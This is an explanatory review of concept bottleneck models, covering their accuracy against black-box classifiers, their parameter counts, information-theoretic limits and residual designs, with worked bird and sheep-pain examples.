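# Can concept-based models with few parameters match black-box accuracy and stay explainable in human terms?

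## What is a concept-based model, and what would it mean to match a black box?

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that makes predictions using concepts, which are properties a person can name and recognise. To classify a bird, for example, it first estimates whether the bird has a curved beak, a red wing or a striped chest, then predicts the species from those estimates. An ordinary deep neural network predicts the species from pixels using many internal numbers with no agreed meaning, so people call it a black box.

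The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), which predicts the concepts from the input and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the design its usual form and traced the idea to systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals through human-chosen attributes. End-to-end neural networks soon overtook those systems in accuracy. This led to a belief that reasoning in human terms reduces accuracy, and much of the later research tests whether it has to.

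Concept-based models are one of five families of neural networks with built-in explanations that Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) identify in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*. The other four are based on weights for input features, transparent functions, comparison with typical examples, and logical rules. All five differ from post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method interprets a network after training.

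### One photograph, six concepts

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues built a CBM small enough to follow by hand. It distinguishes Le Conte's sparrow from the Savannah sparrow using six concepts: warm-coloured eyebrow, warm-coloured chest, plain sides, crested head, white throat and striped chest.

Suppose the photograph shows a Savannah sparrow. A neural network with fixed weights turns the pixels into a feature vector, a long list of numbers that summarises the image. Six small classifiers use that vector to mark one concept each as "present" or "absent". For each species, a logistic regression then adds up the weights of the concepts that are present and converts the sum into a probability.

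Bogani and colleagues give the example of a photograph in which the model misses the bird's striped chest and so gets the species wrong. The following weights are invented to show how this happens: +2 for a striped chest, +1 for a white throat and −1.5 for a warm-coloured eyebrow. A positive sum means Savannah and a negative sum means Le Conte's. The classifiers find the throat and the eyebrow but miss the chest, so the sum is −0.5, which corresponds to a 38% probability of Savannah, and the model answers Le Conte's. A user sees "striped chest" greyed out on the screen, looks at the bird, finds the stripes and switches the concept on. The sum rises to 1.5 and the probability to 82%, so the model now answers Savannah without any retraining.

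The model computes f(h(g(x))) for an image x. The backbone g turns the image into a feature vector z = g(x). The concept predictor h turns z into K concept scores, ĉ = h(z), with K = 6 for the sparrows. The head f turns the scores into a predicted label, ŷ = f(ĉ). Koh and colleagues wrote f(g(x)), with a single g for everything up to the concepts. The three-part version follows *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a hundred papers on CBMs, and is more useful here because g is usually a large network that somebody else has already trained, while h and f can be tiny. The scores may be soft (graded values such as 0.8) or hard (yes-or-no decisions, as in the sparrow model). The head is most often a single linear layer, so that a person can see how much each concept counts towards each label.

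The head receives only ĉ. This lowers accuracy unless the image x adds no information about the label y once the concepts c are known, a condition statisticians write as y ⊥ x | c. The concepts' sufficiency is how fully their true values determine the label. If two species have the same values for all six concepts, no head can use correct concept values to tell them apart, however good the backbone is.

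Some similar models lack the bottleneck. A network can predict concepts and species side by side from the same features, but then editing a concept doesn't change the species prediction. Another design gives the head both the concepts and a direct path from the image, known as a side channel. Koh and colleagues object that users of this design can no longer correct one concept in isolation, since the side channel may also carry information about the same property.

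### Correcting a concept

The user's correction in the sparrow example is an intervention, in which a person replaces a predicted concept value and the head recomputes the label. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that in a standard CBM, only the corrected concept value changes. If a user marks the wing as red, the score for "black wing" stays the same. Koh and colleagues avoided this in their bird experiments by correcting related concepts as a group. They assumed that a person looking at a wing would report its colour once, rather than answer a yes-or-no question for every colour.

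Soft scores add a complication because the head may take an unbounded number as input, while the user can only answer yes or no. Koh and colleagues converted a "yes" to the 95th percentile of the concept's training scores and a "no" to the 5th, a choice they call ad hoc.

An intervention changes only a number inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee. Swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it, but a model can still use "swelling" as a concept. Correcting that concept's value can improve the diagnosis, even though reducing the swelling itself would not treat the arthritis.

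### Three ways to train the parts

A supervised CBM learns from examples that each include an input, its label and its true concept values. People have to supply the concept values only for training, because the finished model predicts them itself. Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train such a model.

In independent training, the concept predictor learns to predict true concepts from images, while the head separately learns to predict labels from true concepts. When the model is in use, the head receives predicted concepts instead, including any errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a mismatch between training and testing. But independent training suits interventions, because a user's correction gives the head the same kind of value it learned from.

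Sequential training first trains the concept predictor, then fixes it and trains the head on its predictions. The head can therefore adapt to the predictor's habitual mistakes. If the predictor often mistakes a rufous belly for a red one, the head can learn to give "red belly" less weight. A head trained on true concept values would not learn this adjustment because it never sees those mistakes. Interventions become harder to get right, however, because the head has learned to use the scores the concept predictor normally produces and, as Knab and colleagues note, a user does not necessarily know what those scores are.

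Joint training adjusts everything at once. It minimises the sum of two kinds of error over all training examples i and concepts j:

L = Σᵢ [ T(ŷᵢ, yᵢ) + λ Σⱼ C(ĉᵢⱼ, cᵢⱼ) ]

T is the task loss, which measures how far the predicted label is from the true one, and C is the concept loss, which does the same for a single concept. The positive number λ sets the weight of the concept losses relative to the task loss. As λ approaches zero, the concept losses stop affecting training and the result is an ordinary network. As λ grows very large, the concepts take priority and the scheme approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for their birds. Because the inner sum runs over 112 concepts, this value gives the task loss and the average concept loss about equal weight.

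Joint training is the only one of these schemes in which errors in predicting the label change the concept scores. This can improve accuracy, but it also allows leakage, where a score for "red wing" carries information about the species beyond whether the wing is red.

### The bird dataset

Most comparisons in this field use a set of bird photographs called Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, gathered 11,788 images of 200 species from Flickr, about 60 for most species. They took 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online guide for identifying birds. These attributes fall into 28 groups, such as belly colour, which has 15 options. Paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marked the attributes on every image, along with the position and visibility of 15 body parts.

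The attribute labels are rough because a single worker with no special knowledge of birds labelled each image, and one worker's "red" belly could be another's "rufous". Koh and colleagues therefore cleaned the labels by majority vote within each species. If workers marked black wings in more than half of the crow photographs, every crow photograph is labelled as having black wings. The team then dropped any attribute that fewer than ten species had after the vote, which left 112. Most later papers use this version, in which every image of a species has the same values for the 112 concepts.

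The cleaning has side effects. A sparrow photographed from behind can carry the label "striped chest" even though its chest is not visible, and Bogani and colleagues had to pick their photographs by hand to avoid such cases. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out that every species now also has its own fixed pattern of 112 values. A model that recognises the species by any means could therefore fill in every concept correctly without looking for any of them in the photograph.

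Another problem is that the images overlap with ImageNet, the large photo collection used to pretrain many vision backbones, as Caltech warns on the dataset's page. A pretrained backbone may already have been trained on some of the test images.

### Three tests for a match

To match a black box with few parameters and stay explainable, a concept-based model must be accurate, small and understandable to people. Any one of these is easy to achieve alone. A side channel can raise accuracy, a small backbone reduces the parameter count, and a six-concept model is easy to read even when it is often wrong. The interesting case is a single model that meets all three requirements.

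The first test is whether the CBM matches a stated black box on task accuracy, the share of labels predicted correctly. The accuracy gap is the CBM's task accuracy minus the black box's, in percentage points, so it is negative when the CBM is less accurate. The gap depends on which black box is chosen. Koh and colleagues used the same network trained without the concept loss. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) measures the gap against a linear probe, a single layer of weights that predicts the label directly from the same vision encoder's features. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compares CBMs built on ResNet50, a widely used image network, with an ordinary ResNet50 classifier.

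All of these black boxes share a backbone with the CBM, which makes them easier to match than the best model available for the task. If the backbone blurs fine feather patterns, both the black box and the CBM lose that information, and the accuracy gap between them doesn't reflect the loss. The best available model may have a stronger backbone, more training data, or weights tuned end to end for the task. As an invented example, if a CBM scores 80%, a black box on the same backbone 82%, and the best known model 92%, the CBM is 2 points behind the black box and 12 behind the best model. Using concepts accounts for 2 of those 12 points, and the backbone accounts for the other 10.

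A researcher needs the first figure to know how much accuracy a concept layer loses, while someone deciding whether to give up the best classifier for an explainable one needs the second. The linear probe is an especially weak black-box baseline because a CBM may have extra layers in its concept predictor, as Tapli and colleagues' does, and can then fit patterns that the probe cannot.

The second test, fewer parameters, also requires stating whether the count is of all the weights needed to run the model, the weights trained for the task, or the concepts. The head of the sparrow model has six weights and an intercept, but it is useless without the neural network in front of it.

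The third test is whether explanations are true of the model and usable by people. Saralajew and colleagues describe two ways an explanation can be untrue. In the first, called leakage, the head uses information that the named concepts do not express. In the second, the head uses only the concept scores, but a score depends on the wrong evidence, as when "curved beak" responds to the look of the whole bird. The score then lacks grounding. This also makes interventions less reliable, because a user who inspects the beak and corrects the score is changing a number that the head learned to use as general evidence about the species.

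Concept accuracy, the share of concept values predicted correctly, cannot rule out either fault. It can also make a model look better than it is, because most concepts are absent from most birds. Koh and colleagues put the ratio of present to absent concepts at about one to nine on average, so a predictor that always answered "absent" would be right about nine times in ten. Alshami and colleagues therefore measure leakage and grounding separately from both kinds of accuracy.

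Measuring usability requires testing people, not just the model. A true explanation could still list more concepts than anyone would check. Bogani and colleagues used only six concepts to spare their participants the effort of a longer list. Their experimental design tests usability directly by comparing four groups. One group classifies birds unaided, one sees only the model's answer, one also sees its concepts, and one can change the concepts and see how the answer changes. If the last two groups decide no better than the group that saw only the answer, the concepts have not helped them decide, however accurate the model is.

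## Does a concept layer add parameters or save them?

A concept-based model can be small by one count of its parameters and large by another. Parameters are the numbers in a neural network that are set during training. Most are weights, which multiply values in the network to help compute later ones. Researchers who call a model small may be counting all its weights, which determine how much memory it takes up, or only the weights trained for the task. A third count covers the readable weights, which link concepts to labels and which a person has to go through to learn how the model turns concepts into an answer.

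### Counting weights for 200 birds

ResNet-50 turns a photograph into n = 2,048 features, and the CUB dataset has m = 200 species. A direct linear head needs one weight for every pairing of a feature with a species, which makes 2,048 × 200 = 409,600, ignoring the small bias terms. A concept layer splits this step in two. With K = 112 concepts, the usual number for CUB, the count is:

2,048 × 112 + 112 × 200 = 229,376 + 22,400 = 251,776

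The path through the concepts has 157,824 fewer weights than a direct head, a saving of 39%, but it is more restricted. Its two linear steps together are equivalent to a single 2,048 × 200 matrix of rank at most 112, which means that every species' column is a mixture of the same 112 patterns of feature weights. A direct head can give each species its own pattern.

In general, the concept path is smaller when:

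K(n + m) < nm, or K < nm / (n + m)

For these birds, a concept layer saves weights only if it has no more than 409,600 / 2,248, or about 182, concepts. This limit is below the number of labels for any backbone, so a layer with at least as many concepts as labels adds weights. For example, with two species, two concepts take more weights than a direct head.

These numbers are small compared with the backbone. ResNet-50 has about 23.5 million weights without its original head, so the saving from 112 concepts is 0.7% of the backbone. Even removing the direct head would shrink the model by less than 2%.

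### Most real concept layers are past the limit

In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) take their concepts from the features of a trained black-box model. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each feature vector using a few entries from a learned dictionary. GPT-4.1 then names the entries and labels sample images for each one, and the team trains a concept layer and a head on the frozen backbone. The table compares their concept counts with the limits given by the formula.

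| Task and backbone | Labels | Weights in a direct head | Most concepts that save weights | Concepts used | Weights in the concept path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB), ResNet-18 | 200 | 102,400 | 143 | 278 | 0.20 million |
| Skin lesions (ISIC2018), ResNet-50 | 7 | 14,336 | 6 | 73 | 0.15 million |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 2,048,000 | 671 | 2,648 | 8.07 million |

All three models are past the limit. For birds and skin lesions this hardly matters, because the extra weights add less than 1% to the total. On ImageNet the concept path makes the whole model about 24% larger than an ordinary ResNet-50. Label-free CBM, an earlier method in the same comparison, used 4,523 concepts on ImageNet, which makes the model about 46% larger. Alshami and colleagues' benchmark includes automatically discovered concept sets with 4,741, 6,144 and 8,192 entries, all too large to save weights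 on any 200-label task.

Modelling how concepts depend on each other can require many more parameters. According to *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, an ordinary layer that predicts 900 concepts from 256 features has 231,000 weights, while Amortized SCBM, which models these dependencies, needs 104 million. That is about what a layer would need to predict a separate number from the same features for each of the 405,450 pairs of concepts, counting each concept's pairing with itself. The latent-class model represents the dependencies through ten hidden groups and needs 243,000 weights.

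Designers can also change what the concept predictor learns without making it bigger. In *Towards more holistic interpretability*, Huang, Lai and Yue (2025) wanted a concept such as "throat" to depend on the throat rather than on the head or the background. Their lightweight disentangled CBM (LDCBM) sorts the backbone's filters, the pattern detectors inside an image network, into groups whose members tend to respond to the same pictures. An extra term in the training loss then rewards filters for behaving alike within a group and differently across groups.

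According to the abstract of the paper's March 2026 version, LDCBM needs less than 5% more parameters and computation than a plain CBM. But the paper's table lists 11.26 million weights for both models, which makes sense, since an extra loss term changes the values of the weights but not their number. A concept embedding model, which passes on a vector for each concept instead of a single score, has 13.89 million, or 23% more. LDCBM reached 66.2% task accuracy on the birds against 60.8% for the plain CBM, a gain that can't come from size. However, it is slower, at about 6.2 milliseconds per image against 1.6. Huang and colleagues did not include an unconstrained ResNet-18, but by the formula it would have about 23,000 more weights than either CBM, a difference of 0.2%.

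### The weights a person reads

In the 112-concept bird model, the readable weights are the 22,400 in the head, 112 for each species. The other 229,376 compute the concept scores from unnamed features and are not readable. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that their own models have the same limit, with an interpretable final layer but black-box concept prediction.

Even 112 weights are too many for most people to take in, so researchers often train the head with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. If five nonzero weights remain per species on average, the whole head has 1,000 weights to read. De Santis and colleagues instead count the concepts that matter for a single decision. They multiply each concept's score by its weight for a label, ignore the sign, and count how many of the largest products are needed to reach 95% of the sum. Suppose four concepts contribute 3.0,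 1.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The sum is 5.0 and the target is 4.75, so the count is three. They call the average count over images and labels the Number of Contributing Concepts.

A model can explain a decision with few concepts even when it has many concepts and weights. The ImageNet model chooses among 2,648 concepts and has more total weights than its black-box counterpart, yet De Santis and colleagues can train its head so that about five concepts account for 95% of a typical decision.

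### Training fewer weights with LoRA

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the trained weights and leaves the total more or less alone. Suppose one layer of a pretrained network multiplies its input by a 512 × 512 matrix W₀, which has 262,144 weights. Ordinary fine-tuning updates all of them. LoRA keeps W₀ fixed and adds two thin matrices beside it. Matrix A reduces the 512 inputs to 16 numbers, and matrix B expands those 16 numbers back to 512. The layer adds the result to the output of W₀, so its effective matrix is:

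W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here r = 16 is the rank of the update and α is a constant that scales it. B starts at zero, so training begins with the pretrained network. Training changes only A and B, which together have 16 × (512 + 512) = 16,384 weights, about 6% as many as the original matrix. Once training ends, an engineer can multiply B by A and add the scaled product to W₀. The finished layer then has as many weights as the original.

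LoRA's parameter count follows the same formula as a concept layer's, with the rank r in place of the number of concepts K. But LoRA adds a narrow path beside the full one, whereas a bottleneck replaces the full path with a narrow one. LoRA reduces the number of parameters trained when adapting a model, but it doesn't help explain the model because its 16 intermediate numbers don't correspond to named concepts.

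Adapters are a related method. *AdapterTune* (Khazem, 2026) inserts a small module after each block of a frozen vision transformer. The module narrows the features, applies a nonlinear function, widens them again and adds the result to the original features. Khazem trained less than 1.5% as many weights as full fine-tuning does. Across five datasets and three backbones, accuracy averaged about 15 points higher than with a new head alone. The largest gain was on photographs of house numbers, where the smallest backbone's accuracy rose from 44.5% to 95.3%, so frozen features can evidently lack much of what a task needs.

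Adapters also beat full fine-tuning in 10 of the 15 cases, but that result is weaker than it looks. Every method used the same training settings, which seem to have suited full fine-tuning badly, since in some cases it did worse than training only the head. None of these models used concepts.

### Pain in sheep

In *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026) tried both LoRA and a concept bottleneck for judging pain from photographs of sheep's faces. Trained assessors do this with a clinical scale that describes the eyes, ears and nose. The dataset has 334 images of sheep in no pain, 126 in moderate pain and 24 in severe pain. All the models use a ResNet-18 to encode each visible eye, ear and nose.

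The main measure is Cohen's kappa (κ), the agreement with the true labels beyond what chance would produce given how common each label is. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. A model that always answers "no pain" is right on 69% of these images but has a κ of 0.

| Model | κ | Accuracy | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain encoder, no explanation | 0.609 | 83.1% | 11.2 million |
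| Attention to clinical phrases | 0.578 | 81.4% | 11.5 million |
| Attention to clinical phrases, with LoRA | 0.529 | 79.9% | 1.18 million |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.524 | 80.4% | 11.3 million |

The attention model compares each part of the face with phrases from the clinical scale and shows which phrases it weighted most. It also had a direct path from the image to the answer, and it made almost no use of the phrases, even though its explanations looked convincing. When Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán removed the phrases one at a time, each removal changed the score of the predicted pain level by about 0.0001, on scores that ranged from about 1 to 10.

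The bottleneck closes that path by scoring eight facial states, such as "ear rotated" and "eye partly closed", and using a linear head to compute the three pain levels from those eight scores alone. The head has 8 × 3 = 24 weights, so a person can read all of it, even though training updated 11.3 million weights in the whole model. The bottleneck's κ was 0.085 lower than the plain encoder's, with no reduction in trained weights. That difference is about one standard deviation across the five test rounds, and Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán do not claim that any single difference in the table is significant.

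LoRA cut the trained weights to 1.18 million, a reported 9.6% of the network, but the study used it only on the attention model, not on the bottleneck. The attention model's explanations had failed the removal test, so no model in the study has both few trained weights and an explanation that affects the answer. LoRA also took longer training and a higher rank to improve accuracy. With rank 8 and 60 passes through the data, it reached a κ of only 0.391. With rank 16 and up to 150 passes, it reached 0.529.

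The bottleneck's concept accuracy was 80.1%, below the 86.9% from always naming the most common state for each part of the face. That baseline is high because flat ears and open eyes alone make up 72% of the annotations. The bottleneck was better at detecting less common states. It found 52.5% of the rotated ears, which are 9.1% of all ears, and 58.7% of the partly closed eyes, which are 14.2% of all eyes. Averaged over the seven states with enough examples, it found 56.3% of cases, against 42.9% for the baseline. It was less accurate on healthy-looking faces but caught more signs of pain, which is a sensible tradeoff for a pain detector.

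The model failed on the nose. The "extended V" shape, which indicates severe pain, occurs once in the dataset. In a dozen test images that Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán inspected, the model assigned this shape to six of eleven noses, all of which the annotators had marked as relaxed, and counted it as evidence of no pain. It was applying the label to some other visual cue.

Two variants of the model suggest that κ and concept accuracy are only loosely connected. When the team trained the bottleneck without concept labels, κ stayed at 0.528 while concept accuracy fell to 10.9%. When they removed the step that shares information between parts of the face, concept accuracy rose to 91.1% and κ fell to 0.446. Sharing that information made each concept score more useful for predicting pain but less accurate about the eye or ear it was meant to describe.

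### Frozen CLIP and medical images

Another way to train few weights is to freeze the backbone, get the concept scores from text, and train only the head. CLIP is a pair of networks, trained on captioned images, that turns images and phrases into vectors in the same space. The score for a phrase such as "irregular border" is the cosine similarity between its vector and the image's vector.

This approach did poorly on medical images. *AdaCBM* (Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues, MICCAI 2024) tested LaBo, a CBM of this kind, with ten concepts per label. LaBo classified 73.0% of skin disease images correctly, while a plain linear head on the same CLIP features got 80.9%. For blood cell types, LaBo got 54.5% and the linear head got 74.5%. The frozen features evidently contained useful information that was missing from the concept scores.

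Chowdhury and colleagues explain this geometrically. Each phrase defines a fixed boundary in the space of image vectors, and the concept score measures where an image lies relative to that boundary. Training the head can only rescale and shift those scores. If CLIP places two diseases on the same side of the "irregular border" boundary and at the same distance from it, no weight on that concept can separate them.

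The argument holds for a single concept but is too strong for a set of concepts, because a weighted sum of their scores defines a new boundary. With 40 concepts for four blood-cell types, the head can combine 40 directions in a 768-dimensional space. More concepts give it more directions, which helps explain why these models tend to improve as the concept set grows. Slow training was also part of the problem. LaBo reached 69.2% on the blood cells and 80.3% on the skin images after 10,000 passes through the data with 50 concepts per label.

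To close the accuracy gap, AdaCBM adds a small trainable adapter between CLIP's image network and the concept scores. The adapter changes the image vectors but leaves the phrase vectors fixed. With ten concepts per label, AdaCBM scored 82.8% on skin disease, 74.1% on blood cells and 78.3% on images of the retina, against 80.9%, 74.5% and 78.0% for the linear head. This nearly closed the gap but did not make the model smaller. A single adapter layer on 768 features has about 590,000 weights, whereas a linear head for four blood-cell types has 3,072. The method also uses no concept labels, so training does not ensure that an image moves towards "irregular border" only when its border is irregular.

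Chowdhury and colleagues also tried LoRA, but only with an ordinary linear head. LoRA did worse than the same head on frozen features in all three tasks, by up to 6.9 points on the retina images. Khazem's adapters had improved on a new head every time, so the benefit of adapting a backbone varies with the task and the method.

Frozen CLIP is still a problem in later results on skin lesions. In De Santis and colleagues' comparison, a CBM with automatically discovered concepts on a frozen CLIP vision transformer reached 43.9% task accuracy when about five concepts explained each decision. Their own model scored 72.8% under the same limit, and its black-box counterpart scored 79.4%. They needed no adapter because they first trained a whole ResNet-50 on skin lesions and then built the concept layer on top, so their approach does not save trained weights.

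### A smaller concept model against a larger black box

In the same comparison, the CLIP-based model had 88.3 million total weights and De Santis and colleagues' model had 25.7 million, so the smaller model performed much better. But both are concept-based, and the smaller one had a backbone trained for the task. These studies compare either models on the same backbone or concept-based models with each other. None compares a smaller concept-based model with a larger black box, so they cannot show that concepts let a small model perform as well as a large one.

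A large saving in total weights has to come from the backbone. Replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-18 removes about 12 million weights, nearly 80 times as many as the 112-concept layer saves on the bird task. A direct test would compare a ResNet-18 CBM with a ResNet-50 black box trained on the same photographs. It would also need an ordinary ResNet-18, because if that network matched the ResNet-50 too, the smaller backbone would be enough without the concepts.

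## Must a model that reasons through concepts lose accuracy?

Whether a model restricted to concepts is less accurate than a black box depends on the concepts. A concept layer can preserve or lose information that a backbone's features hold about the label, but it can't add any. Many researchers conclude from this that the model must be less accurate, but two groups deny that the loss is necessary.

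### Why information can only be lost

The argument for a loss of accuracy uses mutual information, written I(Y; C), which measures how much learning C reduces uncertainty about Y on average. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If a bird is equally likely to belong to any of four species, identifying its species takes 2 bits, and a clue that always rules out two of the four provides 1 bit.

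Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, write the argument as a chain:

I(Y; Ŷ) ≤ I(Y; C) ≤ I(Y; Z)

Y is the label, Z the backbone's features, C the concept scores and Ŷ the head's prediction. The chain follows from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot increase the information it contains about its source.

The proof is short. The information that Z and C hold together can be split up in two ways:

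I(Y; Z, C) = I(Y; Z) + I(Y; C | Z) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; Z | C)

The bar means "for someone who already knows". Since the model computes C from Z alone, C is no news to someone who knows Z, so I(Y; C | Z) = 0. This leaves:

I(Y; Z) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; Z | C)

The last term is never negative, so I(Y; C) cannot exceed I(Y; Z). The same steps, with C in place of Z and Ŷ in place of C, prove the other half of the chain.

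The last term also equals the information lost at the concept layer. It is zero when the features contain no information beyond the concept scores, a condition Alshami and colleagues list as an assumption behind CBMs in general.

The head loses no accuracy if it can represent the best way to predict the label from the concepts. A linear head sometimes can't. For example, if very low and very high body temperatures both indicate illness, no single weight on temperature will separate the sick from the healthy.

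### A ceiling of 75%

Suppose four equally common species differ in two concepts as follows:

| Species | Red wing | Curved beak | Best possible accuracy from the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | 100% |
| B | yes | no | 100% |
| C | no | yes | 50%, shared with D |
| D | no | yes | 50%, shared with C |

A model given only the true yes-or-no values can always identify A and B. For the other half of the birds, it can't distinguish C from D and will be right half the time. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed ¼ + ¼ + ½ × ½ = 75%. The concepts provide 1.5 of the 2 bits needed.

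The same method gives the accuracy ceiling for any set of concepts. The ceiling is the share of all examples that a model gets right by predicting the most common label for each pattern of concept values. If all species are equally common and each has one fixed pattern, the ceiling is the number of different patterns divided by the number of species, which is 3/4 in this example.

Adding a concept raises the maximum accuracy only if it separates species that match on all the other concepts. "Has feathers" would not help here, but "striped chest" would raise the maximum to 100% if C had stripes and D did not. The choice of concepts matters more than the number, but too few concepts cannot separate every species. Six yes-or-no concepts form at most 64 patterns, too few for the 200 species in CUB, while eight form up to 256.

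Losing information does not always reduce accuracy. Suppose two species share a pattern, and nine in ten birds with that pattern belong to the more common one. A concept model that always names the common species is right 90% of the time. Now suppose the photograph also shows the habitat. Half of these birds live in woodland, where the common species makes up 99% of them, and half in marshes, where it makes up 81%. Knowing the habitat changes the probabilities, but the common species is still the best guess in both places, so accuracy stays at 90%.

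The chain also describes ideal predictors, whereas real networks learn from limited data. If a black box reaches 70% accuracy, a concept model with a 75% ceiling could still match it. A supervised CBM even has an advantage in training, because it learns from concept labels that the black box doesn't receive.

### Soft scores can exceed the ceiling

The 75% ceiling applies to true yes-or-no values, but many models pass graded scores to the head. Suppose the score for "red wing" tends to be 0.1 for species C and 0.2 for species D. Both scores mean the wing is probably not red, and both round to "no". A head that receives the unrounded scores can use the difference to tell C from D, so its accuracy can reach 100%.

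Ordinary training does little to stop this leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes it to the training objective, which requires each score to predict its concept but does not prevent the score from carrying other information.

*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests an extreme case by replacing the concepts with random mixtures of the backbone's features. As the number of mixtures grew, accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, caught up with that of a classifier without a bottleneck. With as many mixtures as features, the head can almost always reconstruct the original features. No information is then lost, so I(Y; C) equals I(Y; Z), even though none of the "concepts" means anything.

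### The argument that the trade-off is a myth

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes is just as accurate. Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, where different algorithms performed within 1% of each other on the same data. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting these improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

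To explain why simple models so often do well, Rudin points to the Rashomon effect, the existence of many different models with almost the same accuracy. The statistician Leo Breiman named it after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes in incompatible ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model in a class F whose training loss L̂ is within a small margin θ of the best model f̂:

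R = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

If this set is large, some of its members may well be simple. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial example. They take a complex class of 100,000 models, 1% of which are good, and let the "simple" class be a random sample of it. With a sample of 526 models, one can be 99% sure that the best model in the sample is close to the best in the full class. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156 models.

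Real simple models are not a random sample, so the main theorem relies on two conditions instead of random sampling. First, every good complex model must have a simple model close to it. Second, the loss must be smooth, so that models close to each other have similar losses. When both conditions hold and the Rashomon set is large enough, it must contain simple models.

Large Rashomon sets tend to come from noisy data, where even the best model makes many mistakes. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) contrasts such data with image recognition, where a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Her claim that the trade-off disappears applies to noisy problems, and she accepts that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language.

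Rudin's argument also assumes features that are already meaningful, such as age or the number of past arrests. A model that starts from these features has no concept layer, so it can lose information only in the head. Her argument therefore gives a reason to expect I(Y; Ŷ) to be close to I(Y; C), but no reason to expect I(Y; C) to be close to I(Y; Z). In the four-species example, no head can exceed 75% accuracy using true concept values, however many good heads exist.

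The theorem's coverage condition leads to the same conclusion. Here the complex class is all image networks, and the simple class is the networks that use only true concept values. An accurate network separates C from D, but no model in the simple class does, so none of them closely approximates an accurate network.

The Rashomon argument is more useful for choosing a head. Predicting a species from a table of concept values, some of them wrong, is a noisy problem with meaningful features. Rudin's results suggest that a small linear head will often be about as accurate as a complex one on such problems.

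Rudin's example for images is a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. But these networks explain their classifications with example image parts, so their accuracy does not show that a list of named concepts would be enough to match a black box.

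### Recovering the lost information with a residual

A different reply accepts that concepts may be insufficient and adds a side channel. In *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025), Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had required the concepts to preserve nearly all the information about the label. *The Standard Interpretable Model*, which shares several of its authors, drops this requirement. It adds a residual r, which scores the labels directly from the features:

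total score = F(c(z)) + r(z)

F is the concept model's head, and c(z) stands for the concept scores. Training F and the residual r together on the total score can stop the concept model from learning once the residual predicts the labels well. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of recognising apples, where the concepts are "round" and "size" and the residual can use texture. If texture is the easier clue, this happens quickly.

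They avoid this by giving each part its own loss. The concept model learns to predict the label by itself. The residual then learns to correct the concept model's scores. A stop-gradient treats those scores as fixed numbers, so training the residual doesn't change the concept model.

The construction is meant to satisfy two conditions:

- **Isolation:** removing the residual after training leaves exactly the model that training without a residual would have produced. This requires the residual's loss to leave the backbone unchanged too, since a change in the features would also change the concept scores.
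- **Consistency:** correcting a concept changes the label scores by the same amount whether the residual is on or off. The sum above has this property because r depends on the image's features and stays the same when a user edits a concept.

Suppose a photograph shows a bird of species D, and the concept model gives C and D a score of 3 each, A a score of 0 and B a much lower score. These scores correspond to probabilities of about 49% each for C and D. The residual detects a difference in the birds' shape that no concept describes and adds 3 to D's score, raising its probability to 95%. With such a residual, the combined model can identify all four species, while the concept model alone is still limited to 75% accuracy.

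Consistency does not guarantee that a correction will change the answer. Suppose another photograph produces the same scores, but the bird is really an A. The concept predictor has missed the bird's red wing, and the residual has wrongly raised D's score. A user switches "red wing" on, which adds 4 to A's score in both models. A now wins in the concept model, with 4 points to 3 each for C and D, but D still wins in the combined model with 6.

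### Is the trade-off an artefact of design?

Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability exists only because of how people design models. The four species show why this cannot be true of a single prediction. Barbiero and colleagues require, among other things, that an interpretable model's output not change unless a concept changes. If a photograph of species C and one of species D have the same concept values, a model that meets this requirement must give the same answer for both, so at least one answer is wrong. No design can meet the requirement and get both right without adding a concept that distinguishes the two birds.

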